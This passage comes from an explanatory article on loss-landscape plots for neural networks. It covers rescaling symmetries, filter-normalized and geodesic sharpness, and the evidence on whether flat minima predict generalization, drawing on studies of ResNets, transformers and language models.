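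The two-weight model has the same symmetry. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves its output unchanged but raises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 4 to about 200. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, choosing α suitably can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, they could make many eigenvalues large at once.

Two other definitions of flatness also failed. One measures the volume of the connected region where the loss stays close to its minimum. Rescaling can extend that region indefinitely, so its volume is infinite for every minimum and all minima count as equally flat. The other takes the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until the length of its weight vector equals that distance. The neighbourhood then includes a network whose first layer is zero, so the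 highest loss is at least that of a network that gives the same answer to every input.

These results show that a network can generalize well at a sharp minimum, but not that training ends at such minima. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They also found no similar construction in plain ReLU networks for sharpness measured within a random subspace. But the expected curvature of a slice along a plain Gaussian direction is the trace of the Hessian, and their rescaling can make that trace arbitrarily large. The same problem can therefore affect an unnormalized random plot, at least near its centre.

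### Batch size, weight decay and a misleading valley

Li and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces differences in weight scale large enough to make loss plots misleading. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier without skip connections, on CIFAR-10 with batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. Then they plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one, which fitted the popular view that networks trained with small batches generalize better because they reach flat minima.

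They repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at each update. This time the large-batch solution looked much flatter, but the small-batch solution still had the lower test error. They found the same mismatch between apparent flatness and test error in ResNet-56. Without weight decay, its test error under standard training was 8.3% for batches of 128 and 13.9% for batches of 4,096. With weight decay, the errors were 5.9% and 10.6%.

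The size of the weights explains the reversal. Both VGG-9 runs made the same number of passes through the training data, but one pass takes about 390 updates with batches of 128 and only six or seven with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, the weights grew steadily during training, so the small-batch run, with far more updates, ended with larger weights. With weight decay, the extra updates shrank the weights more, so the small-batch run ended with smaller ones. In both experiments, the solution with smaller weights looked sharper, because a step along the line adds the same vector at either end, and that vector changes small weights proportionally more.

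Batch normalization cancels this difference in scale in every layer except the last, which has no batch normalization after it. Li and colleagues call the difference irrelevant because of this cancellation, but the scale of the last layer does change the loss, because it affects how confident the classifier is.

Most of the difference disappeared when each solution was plotted separately along filter-normalized random directions. The large-batch solutions still looked sharper, with and without weight decay, but "not dramatically so".

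### The algorithm

Filter normalization changes only the direction of a slice. The steps are:

1. Draw a direction d with one Gaussian number for each weight in the network.
2. Divide d into filters in the same way as the weights θ. In a convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights across an image, a filter is the block of weights that produces one output map. In a fully connected layer, it is the set of weights feeding one unit.
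3. For filter j of layer i, compute the lengths ‖dᵢⱼ‖ and ‖θᵢⱼ‖, each the square root of a sum of squares. Replace dᵢⱼ with dᵢⱼ·‖θᵢⱼ‖/‖dᵢⱼ‖.
4. Set the entries of d that belong to batch-normalization parameters to zero.

Suppose a filter consists of one unit's incoming weights, (3, 4), which have length 5, and the random draw for them is (1, −1), which has length 1.41. Filter normalization stretches the draw to (3.54, −3.54), which also has length 5. A step of a = 0.1 in that direction then changes the unit's weights by a tenth of their length. A plane needs a second direction, which is drawn independently and normalized the same way.

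We can also work out what the resulting slice measures. Its expected curvature at the centre is no longer the trace of the Hessian but a weighted sum over filters:

Σ (‖θᵢⱼ‖²/nᵢⱼ)·Tᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of weights in the filter and Tᵢⱼ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for those weights. If an equivalent network has a filter whose norm is ten times as large, ‖θᵢⱼ‖² is 100 times as large and Tᵢⱼ is 100 times smaller, so their product stays the same. Filter normalization therefore corrects exactly for the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used, because multiplying or dividing a whole layer scales every filter in it equally.

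Layer normalization is a simpler alternative that scales each layer of d to the same length as that layer of θ. It also cancels the rescaling of whole layers, but it doesn't account for differences between filters. Suppose a layer has two filters with equally many weights, one of length 1 and one of length 10. The layer's length is about 10, and a random direction scaled to that length has a length of about 7 in each filter. At a = 1, the short filter changes by about seven times its own length and the long one by about 0.7 times. Filter normalization changes each by exactly its own length.

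In the VGG-9 experiments, Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between flatness and test error without normalization. Layer normalization made the relation more consistent, but in one pair of plots the flatter solution had the higher test error. Flatness matched test error more closely under filter normalization, and they took this as a sign that filter normalization captures the natural scale of the surface. This agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing a scale, but it can't then also be independent evidence that flatness predicts generalization.

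### Rescaling one unit

Filter normalization fails when the rescaling affects only part of a filter. For example, two hidden units in a plain ReLU network might feed an output with weights (1, 1). Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the output weights to (0.1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged.

The normalized changes to the incoming weights are ten times larger, but the smaller outgoing weight cancels this increase. The two outgoing weights, however, belong to one filter, whose length falls only from 1.41 to 1.005, so the normalized change to the first outgoing weight is still about 0.7 times its former size. That change now multiplies a signal ten times as strong, so it moves the output about seven times as much. If both units were equally active to begin with and the loss is squared error, the outgoing weights' contribution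 to the expected curvature grows about 25-fold.

Increasing the factor increases the curvature without limit, so the argument of Dinh and colleagues also applies to filter-normalized plots, with single units in place of whole layers. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for networks with one hidden layer. One can choose a separate positive factor for each of the m hidden units, so each network belongs to an m-dimensional family of networks that compute the same function.

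Scaling remains a problem in networks with batch normalization. One can multiply a single ReLU unit's learned scale and shift by 10 and divide the later weights applied to its output by 10 without changing what the network computes. Filter normalization doesn't remove the effect of this kind of scaling, although Li and colleagues argue that it removes the effect of weight scaling, so that the batch-normalization parameters can be ignored.

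How much this matters in practice depends on how unbalanced trained networks are. Weight decay should reduce the imbalance, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, and among equivalent networks that sum is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. Comparisons between networks trained with and without weight decay therefore need the most care.

One remedy is to scale each entry of the random direction by the size of the weight it changes. If rescaling multiplies a unit's signal by some factor, the change to its outgoing weight is then divided by the same factor. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues studied measures built this way, called adaptive sharpness, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). The expected curvature becomes Σ wₖ²Hₖₖ, where wₖ is a weight and Hₖₖ is the matching diagonal entry of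 the Hessian. Rescaling individual weights doesn't change this sum if the function stays the same. An earlier remedy, in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), multiplies the curvature by the squared length of a layer's weights, which corrects for rescaling whole layers but not single units.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Filter-normalized plots do too. Suppose a two-class model classifies an image correctly with a margin of 5, giving a loss of log(1 + e⁻⁵). Doubling the last layer's parameters raises the margin to 10 and changes no predicted label. The curvature of the loss under proportional changes to the margin falls from 0.17 to 0.0045, so the more confident copy looks 37 times flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the model's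 output scores by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss.

### Treating equivalent networks as one point

A more thorough approach removes the redundant directions before measuring anything, by treating all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point. The resulting space is called a quotient. In the two-weight model, equivalent settings have the same product p = w₁w₂, so the quotient has one coordinate, p. The loss is (1 − p)², and its curvature in p at the solution is 2, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

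In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) drew such a slice beside a filter-normalized one for a ReLU network with 128 hidden units trained on MNIST. The filter-normalized slice still contains the redundant scale directions that the quotient removes. But taking the quotient doesn't set a unit of length. In the two-weight model, using q = 2p as the coordinate instead of p would change the curvature from 2 to ½. Miyagawa fixes a rule for measuring length in advance, and the flatness values depend on that rule.

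Miyagawa also proved a link to batch size. If a solution fits the training data exactly, and one step of stochastic gradient descent doesn't, on average, increase the squared size of a small displacement from it, then the trace of the Hessian on the quotient is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. At equal learning rates, this allows 64 times as much curvature for batches of 8,192 as for batches of 128. That is consistent with Li and colleagues' normalized plots, which show more curvature for the larger batches, but the bound is only an upper limit, and the theorem covers only networks with a single output and squared error, which excludes VGG-9.

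### Transformers have more symmetries

Language models are transformers, and the weights in their attention layers can be changed in ways other than scaling without affecting the attention. Each layer multiplies the representation of each word or word fragment by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one position draws on another. These dot products depend on the two matrices only through W_Q·W_Kᵀ. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix P and W_K by the inverse transpose of P leaves the attention unchanged.

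Filter normalization corrects for P if P only stretches the columns, because each column is a filter, but it can fail if P mixes them. Suppose W_Q has two perpendicular columns of length 1, and so does W_K. Adding ten times the first query column to the second, and subtracting ten times the second key column from the first, leaves the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ unchanged. The second query column and the first key column now have length 10.05, and each is paired with a column of length 1. A filter-normalized change to any one of the four columns therefore changes the product about ten times as much as before. Scaling each entry of the change by the corresponding weight instead gives the same tenfold increase on average.

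Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that a similar symmetry links the value and output matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. They calculate that the two symmetries make half of the weights redundant in an attention layer with a single head. With H heads of the usual size, the redundant share is 1/(2H), or about 4% for 12 heads. A small redundant share can still distort a plot, since the mixing example needs only two columns. The same symmetry affects low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices that many people train instead of the full weights when fine-tuning a language model, because only the product of the two matrices matters.

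Da Silva and colleagues defined geodesic sharpness to correct for these symmetries. Like ordinary worst-case sharpness, it is the largest rise in the loss within a given distance. But it uses a measure of distance that mixing doesn't change, ignores movements that leave the function unchanged, and follows curved paths suited to the quotient instead of straight lines. They had no exact formula for these paths in attention layers, so they used a second-order approximation. With a first-order approximation, the method reduces to adaptive sharpness.

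Across 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, each fine-tuned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, the rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap (test error minus training error) was −0.41 for adaptive sharpness. For geodesic sharpness it was −0.71 or −0.70, depending on which of two rules for distance was used, which means the sharper model had the *smaller* gap in about 85% of pairs. Across 35 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.06 for adaptive sharpness and 0.28 or 0.38 for geodesic sharpness, so models that were flatter by the geodesic measure tended to have smaller gaps.

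The correction strengthened the relation in both cases, which is good evidence that symmetries had obscured it. But the sign of the relation depends on the task, and da Silva and colleagues say this limits the measure's use for prediction until someone explains why. Even a perfectly corrected plot could show that one model is flatter than another without showing which generalizes better.

Theorists are still studying the geometry of the corrected space. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) start from all the symmetries within attention heads and find that the functionally distinct models form a smooth space, except at unusual settings of the weights.

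The table lists which changes to the weights each method cancels. All of them leave the function unchanged.

| How one scales the step | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling one filter before batch normalization | Rescaling one ReLU unit | Mixing query and key columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | No | No | No | No |
| By layer | Yes | No | No | No |
| By filter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| By individual weight (adaptive) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
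| Geodesic for attention, adaptive elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for ReLU units hold only approximately for GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that is common in transformers. With an original input of 10, dividing the input by 10 and multiplying the output by 10 leaves ReLU's result at 10 but lowers GELU's from 10.0 to 8.4. A reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper objected that scale invariance doesn't hold for activation functions in general, and that all the paper's experiments used ReLU.

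### Choices that remain

Normalization makes distances along the horizontal axis meaningful, but someone still has to choose how far to plot. At distance a from the center, a loss that rises as 4a⁴ is lower than one that rises as a² until a = 0.5 and higher beyond that, so which valley looks wider depends on the range plotted. Resolution also varies between plots. Li and colleagues used 51 by 51 grids by default, but a 251 by 251 grid for their well-known plot of ResNet-56 without skip connections. A coarser grid could have missed some of its ridges.

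The vertical scale can change the apparent shape too. If the loss is 0.001 at the centre, 0.1 halfway out and 10 at the edge, a linear colour scale makes the inner half look uniform, while a logarithmic scale spaces the three values equally. A logarithmic scale can also hide convexity. The bowl 0.01 + a² curves upward everywhere, but its logarithm curves downward where |a| exceeds 0.1, so the plot looks like a narrow funnel.

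Besides its learned scale and shift, each batch-normalization layer stores running averages of the mean and variance for use after training, and anyone plotting a slice has to decide how to treat them. When Li and colleagues interpolated between two solutions, they also interpolated these averages, because otherwise the ends of the line would not reproduce the two networks' actual losses. On random slices, they held all batch-normalization parameters fixed. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to a filter with hundreds of weights, so at a = 1 the filter is about 1.41 times as long as before. Recomputing the averages from data would cancel that extra length, but using the stored averages does not. If eight layers in a row passed it on in full, the signal would grow 16-fold. Outdated averages may therefore cause part of a steep rise in loss far from the centre.

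Finally, one has to decide how many directions to sample. Li and colleagues plotted VGG-9 along ten random filter-normalized directions and got curves of very similar shape. By the rule for repeated draws, ten matching curves out of ten give 95% confidence that at least 74% of directions produce a curve like that. When they redrew the random plane for ResNet-56 without skip connections, the surface was chaotic each time but visibly different. One published plane of such a network is therefore fair evidence that the surrounding loss surface is rugged, but the particular peaks and valleys are specific to that plane.

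## Whether a flat-looking minimum means good generalization

People who compare the widths of two valleys usually want to know which network will do better on new data. They reason that a network in a wide valley should have a low test error, because small changes to its weights barely affect its loss, and moving from training data to test data is like making such a change.

Suppose the training loss near its minimum is ½λa², where a is the displacement from the minimum and λ is the curvature, and the test loss is the same curve shifted by s. The trained network sits at a = 0, where its test loss is ½λs². For a shift of 0.1, the test loss is 0.005 if λ is 1 and 0.5 if λ is 100.

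The picture of a loss valley that shifts between training and test data favours flat minima because it assumes that sharp and flat minima shift by the same distance, which isn't true in classical statistics. When a model of the right form is fitted by maximum likelihood to a large number m of examples, the fit is more precise in sharply curved directions, and the typical squared shift along a direction with curvature λ is 1/(mλ). The expected extra test loss from each direction is then 1/(2m), whatever its curvature. Neural networks may not follow that formula, but the shifted valley alone doesn't show that flat minima generalize better.

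### Three arguments for flat minima

One argument is that flat minima may generalize better because they can be specified with lower precision. *FuNNscope* (2022), a tool for exploring the loss surfaces of small networks, mentions it briefly. If rounding a weight by δ raises the loss by ½λδ², where λ is the curvature, then a quarter of the curvature allows rounding twice as coarse for the same rise in loss, which saves one bit per weight. Only 2ᴷ networks have descriptions of K bits, so if K is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data by luck. A network with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 50,000 independent training images correctly with probability about 2⁻⁷⁶⁰⁰. If a network fits them all and its description is much shorter than 7,600 bits, its true error rate is very probably below 10%.

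But ResNet-56 has 855,770 weights, so 7,600 bits would be less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. The argument is a reason to prefer flat minima, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a network of that size.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds apply to randomly perturbed copies of the trained network. Before seeing the data, one picks a Gaussian distribution over weights with centre w₀ and standard deviation σ. After training, one adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to the trained weights w. With high probability, the average test error of the noisy networks is at most their average training error plus roughly √(K/2m), where K = ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ² and m is the number of training examples. At a flat minimum, σ can be larger for the same average training error, which makes K smaller and the bound tighter.

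With 50,000 images, keeping the added term below 10 percentage points requires K to be at most 1,000, so w can be at most 45σ from w₀. For ResNet-56, the noise is about 925σ long, so it would have to be at least 20 times as long as the distance from w₀ to w. Few networks would still work with that much noise added. Researchers have obtained useful bounds by also optimizing the shape of the noise, but almost all existing bounds are too loose to guarantee anything on current tasks. The bound also depends on the distance from w₀, so flatness alone doesn't determine it. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't imply that sharp minima generalize badly.

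The volume argument is that training is more likely to end in a large region of low loss than in a small one. In high dimensions, slight differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. A region that is 1% wider in each of a million directions has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume. Whether good minima are wider than bad ones is an empirical question, but if they were even slightly wider, training would almost never find the bad ones.

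### Minima made bad on purpose

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) tested whether flatter minima generalize better by deliberately training networks to fit the training data but do badly on new data. The low-loss regions around these networks had much smaller volumes than those around normally trained networks. The paper argues that high dimensionality makes the volume of bad minima so small that optimizers rarely land in them.

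This is the strongest evidence in favour of flat minima, because it addresses why ordinary training avoids bad solutions that also fit the training data. The paper leaves open how to define volume when rescaling can change it, and how to tell where one basin ends.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the volume argument from the claim that flat minima generalize. It compares networks trained on a small part of a dataset with networks trained on all of it. A network that fits all the data also fits the small part, so both kinds are minima of the small dataset's loss. The minima from little data were much larger on that loss surface and generalized extremely poorly. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, random perturbations could move further from them than from any minimum trained on the full dataset.

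The volume argument explains this well. Training on little data misses the good minima because they are so small. But anyone who used flatness to choose between the two networks would pick the wrong one. The result covers the mean, median and minimum distance that random perturbations can travel, though measures based on special directions might do better, according to the paper. Together, the two papers suggest that training favours large minima, but large minima generalize well only when there is enough data.

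### Comparing architectures

Li and colleagues drew their best-known plots to compare architectures. They trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections. They also trained a DenseNet and wider 56-layer networks with two, four and eight times as many filters. Without skip connections, the loss surface was fairly smooth at 20 layers, chaotic at 56 and steeper still at 110. With skip connections, the contour where the loss reaches 0.1 was almost the same at 20 layers as at 110. Wider networks also had smoother surfaces. Li and colleagues judged flatness by eye and concluded that flatter-looking minima consistently had lower test error.

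That is about a dozen architectures, and an appendix gives the errors of the unwidened ResNets. The last column here is the generalization gap, worked out from the two before it:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% | 7.08 |
| ResNet-20 without skip connections | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% | 7.62 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% | 5.84 |
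| ResNet-56 without skip connections | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% | 6.82 |
| ResNet-56 without skip connections | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% | 10.13 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% | 5.75 |
| ResNet-110 without skip connections | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% | 7.71 |

Much of the difference in test error comes from a failure to fit the training data. At 110 layers, removing the skip connections raised the test error by 10.7 points and the training error by 8.7. The 56-layer network without skip connections that started at a learning rate of 0.1 had a surface that looked chaotic every time Li and colleagues redrew it, but the gap between its training and test error is smaller than that of ResNet-20, whose surface is smooth. So the plots are better evidence about which networks are easy to train than about which ones generalize well. Li and colleagues also link the surfaces to ease of training, and note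 that they couldn't train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. The same 56-layer network without skip connections had a gap of 6.8 points at one learning rate and 10.1 at another. Skip connections change what a network can easily learn as well as the shape of its loss, so they could cause both the smooth plot and the low test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid comparing sharpness across architectures for the related reason that a different architecture has a different loss surface.

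### Ranking runs of one recipe

Comparing runs that share an architecture and a dataset is fairer. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-56 eight times, once for each combination of two optimizers, two batch sizes, and weight decay on or off. With the Adam optimizer and weight decay, the test error was 7.67% for batches of 128 and 12.36% for batches of 4,096. The smaller batches also gave lower test error in the other three comparisons, including the two with stochastic gradient descent described earlier. Plotted along normalized directions, the large-batch minima looked somewhat sharper, as they had for VGG-9.

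But these four comparisons all vary batch size, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Large batches also mean fewer updates, which could raise the test error and make the minimum sharper without either causing the other.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, designed a study to separate such causes. They chose three values for each of seven training and design settings, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They aimed to train each to the same training loss, discarded the few that didn't reach it, and tested more than 40 complexity measures against the generalization gap. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks.

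They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than guessing, and −1 if it is always wrong. Their random measure of sharpness finds how much noise, scaled to the size of each weight, a network can take before its training error reaches 10%, and then inverts that amount. This is close to reading the width of a valley from random slices. Their worst-case measure does the same for the most damaging direction. The last column shows how well a rule of thumb about the setting itself did, such as "smaller batches generalize better":

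| What varied | Worst-case sharpness | Random sharpness | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| All networks together | 0.48 | 0.37 | – |

Sharpness did better than the other families of measures, and this study is the best systematic evidence that sharpness is related to generalization. Across all the networks, the worst-case measure ordered about 74% of pairs correctly and the random measure about 68%. The random measure, the one that resembles a plot, had almost no relation to the gap when only weight decay varied. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, the relation had the wrong sign.

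The rules of thumb matched or nearly matched worst-case sharpness for five of the seven settings, and for dropout they were far better. Someone who knows how two networks were trained may therefore learn little more from their sharpness. Jiang and colleagues tested this by calculating how much each measure reveals about which of two networks has the larger generalization gap when up to two of the settings are already known. In the least favourable case, worst-case sharpness removed 5% of the remaining uncertainty and random sharpness 2%, compared with 16% for a slightly noisy copy of the true gap.

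An average can also hide complete failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 measures on pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, such as two layers versus three. They trained ten networks for each configuration and compared all 100 pairs of networks for each pair of configurations, about 1.6 million comparisons in total. Every measure had at least one change of setting for which it ranked the two networks wrongly every time.

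That test is strict, since a single bad case out of many fails a measure. Some measures were reliable for a large share of the changes, and most correctly predicted that more training data shrinks the gap. But on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth varied, although Jiang and colleagues had found sharpness most successful there. Dziugaite and colleagues used different ranges of settings from Jiang and colleagues, and no dropout. They also discarded comparisons where the difference in generalization was within the noise, which removed about 92% of those that varied width. Someone with a single pair of plots can't tell whether the measure works in their case.

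Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers (transformers that classify images), all trained on CIFAR-10. They compared only the models with a training error of 1% or less. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, those with sharper minima clearly tended to have higher test error. When they pooled the groups, two versions of the sharpness measure had correlations of 0.30 and −0.36 with test error. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and many had the same test error even though their sharpness differed tenfold.

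Their explanation is that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. High learning rates lead to flatter minima, and for ResNets trained from scratch they also tend to improve generalization. Sharpness can then correctly rank the runs by generalization, but only as a proxy for the learning rate, which the person who trained them already knows.

*Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures are fragile, and scores their fragility on image classifiers of three architectures. The number of parameters, which training can't change, scores 0. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure scores about 0.5, or about 0.25 when the noise is scaled to the size of the weights. This suggests that scaling the noise makes the measure more stable, though still sensitive to details of training.

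### Flat networks that memorize

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method, SAM, that reduces the loss and its sharpness at the same time, and reported better generalization. An intervention like this is more informative than a correlation, but SAM could also help for reasons unrelated to flatness.

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a case simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks use ReLU and have two layers of weights. Wen, Li and Ma measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which also determines the expected curvature of a random slice.

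If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's input), all the flattest networks that fit the training data generalize, given somewhat more than d examples, where d is the number of values in each input. If the units do have biases, the flattest networks include one that makes no errors on any input and another that only memorizes the training data. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each training example, and that unit responds to no other example. With 30 values per input and 100 training examples, this network is right on only 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

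A network can memorize its training examples and still be as flat as any network that fits them. When the training loss is zero, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. For any example with an answer of 1 or −1, this squared length is at least 2√(d + 1), and a single unit that responds only to that example can reach this bound. A network made of such units therefore has the smallest trace possible for a network that fits the data. To respond to only one example, a unit needs a bias, because without one it usually responds to half of all possible inputs.

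Random slices through the memorizing network and the perfect one have the same expected curvature at the centre, so averaging that curvature over any number of slices can't distinguish the two networks. In experiments, SAM failed to find a network that generalizes when the units had biases. With a simplified form of layer normalization, some of the flattest networks still memorize, but SAM found one that generalizes. Wen and colleagues conclude that something besides low sharpness must explain why SAM succeeded in that case.

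Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the right measure of sharpness can also depend on the data. They studied a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Suppose two solutions with zero training loss have coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½). The first has lower average-case sharpness (1 against 2), but the second has lower worst-case sharpness (½ against 1). Which solution is likely to generalize better depends on whether the true function uses few inputs or many, and no plot of the training loss can show that.

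### Predicting behaviour on shifted data

If flatness protects a network when the loss surface shifts, it should matter most when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on larger models, mainly using worst-case adaptive sharpness.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness didn't reliably distinguish the better models. When sharpness was measured without normalizing the output scores, the flattest models tended to have the highest error, both on ordinary test images and on shifted ones such as sketches.

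Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, sharpness didn't predict which had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet images, and the flatter versions consistently did worse on three test sets with shifted distributions. The likely cause is again the learning rate. High rates during fine-tuning lead to flatter solutions, but they also change more of the features CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features help with unusual images.

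Their most telling test used 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the sentence-pair task used in the tests of geodesic sharpness. The copies differed only in the random seed, so no setting could have affected both sharpness and generalization. They did almost equally well on ordinary test data, but on one part of HANS, a test set of sentence pairs unlike the training data, their error ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

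Geodesic sharpness corrects for more symmetries, which might have revealed a stronger relation, but its correlation with generalization had opposite signs for CLIP and BERT even on ordinary data. For models like these, a flat minimum is not evidence of good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Language models in pre-training

The description-length and PAC-Bayes arguments bound the gap between training and test error. This gap is smaller in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, because the model sees most of its text only once or a few times and has little chance to memorize it. Test error at this stage therefore depends mostly on how low the training loss gets.

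Zhou and colleagues found that a flatter minimum can have a higher loss. They trained a model with 170 million weights for 20,480 steps at each of five batch sizes, from 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens (words or word fragments). Small batches gave wider basins along a random direction, but large batches gave deeper ones, with a lower loss on held-out text.

Their theory treats training as a noisy descent whose noise τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The chance of ending in a given basin is proportional to exp(−F/τ), where

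F = L + (τ/2)·log det H

Here L is the loss at the bottom of a basin, and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is lower for wider basins. Suppose one basin has a loss 0.01 lower and the other has a log det H 100 lower. Training favours the wider basin if τ is above 0.0002 and the deeper one if τ is below that. This is a version of the volume argument, but it assumes very small learning rates and a particular form of noise.

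Every run took the same number of steps, so the runs with the largest batches used 16 times as much text as those with the smallest, which could also explain their lower loss. A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. Zhou and colleagues started with small batches, enlarged them late in training, and reached almost the same loss as the run with large batches throughout, using about a quarter as much text. Dividing the learning rate by 16 also had nearly the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16, as the theory predicts.

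*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares models pre-trained on different amounts of text. More text made the base model better but also more sensitive to random noise in its weights. Noise of a fixed size raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by steadily more as pre-training increased. Choosing the model that best tolerated noise would therefore have selected the one with the least pre-training.

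In these experiments, flatness along random directions did help predict how well a model would withstand later changes to its weights, even though flatter models were worse to begin with. The paper fine-tuned models with 30 million weights on mathematics, code and question answering, keeping the fine-tuning settings fixed. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more fine-tuning damaged its ability to predict text. Eventually the added damage outweighed the benefit of further pre-training. Suppose that more pre-training lowers a model's loss from 3.0 to 2.9, but raises the damage from a later change from 0.1 to 0.3. After that change, the model's loss is 3.2, compared with 3.1 if it had been pre-trained for less time.

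## Lines and planes chosen on purpose

Sharpness describes the area around the final weights. Researchers can also study the training run itself by taking a slice through the initial weights or weights from partway through training. Or they can search weight space for a slice with a shape they have picked in advance. Such slices aren't typical of weight space, so what they show depends heavily on how researchers chose them.

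### From the initial weights to the final ones

The simplest of these slices is the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss mostly fell smoothly along this line. They argued that anyone who knew the right direction could therefore train the network with "a single coarse line search", which means trying a few points along the line and keeping the best.

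Training doesn't follow the line, though, even in their own experiments. One of their models was a deep Boltzmann machine, which learns to generate digits as well as classify them. Its line ran through a local minimum with high error, but training had stayed far from that minimum. In another model, a low but steep obstacle kept training in a narrow canyon away from the line.

In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Jonathan Frankle measured the test loss at 100 points along the line from the initial weights to the trained weights. For larger image classifiers, the loss stayed high most of the way. For ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the loss didn't drop at any measured point before the end, so a coarse line search would have missed the solution.

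Frankle also drew lines from later points in training. The loss rose before it fell along lines that started at iteration 16 of 62,560 for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and at iteration 256 of 112,590 for ResNet-50. The rise disappeared again for lines that started after iteration 8,000 for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50.

Part of this may come from how high the loss is at the starting point. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and an untrained network is usually close to that. If the networks halfway along the line are also close to guessing, the loss looks level when it starts at 2.3, but when it starts at 1.5, after a little training, it rises to about 2.3 before falling. Frankle similarly suggests that the line from the initial weights may look free of obstacles only because the untrained network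 is so bad.

### When the loss rises on the way

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, looked for the conditions under which the loss falls along the whole line. They trained classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and kept those that reached a training loss below 0.1, more than 450 in all. With stochastic gradient descent and learning rates up to 0.03, the loss fell along the whole line every time. With batch normalization and a learning rate of 1, it rose at some point on the line in 83% of cases. With batch normalization, the Adam optimizer and learning rates of 0.03 or more, it rose at some point in every case.

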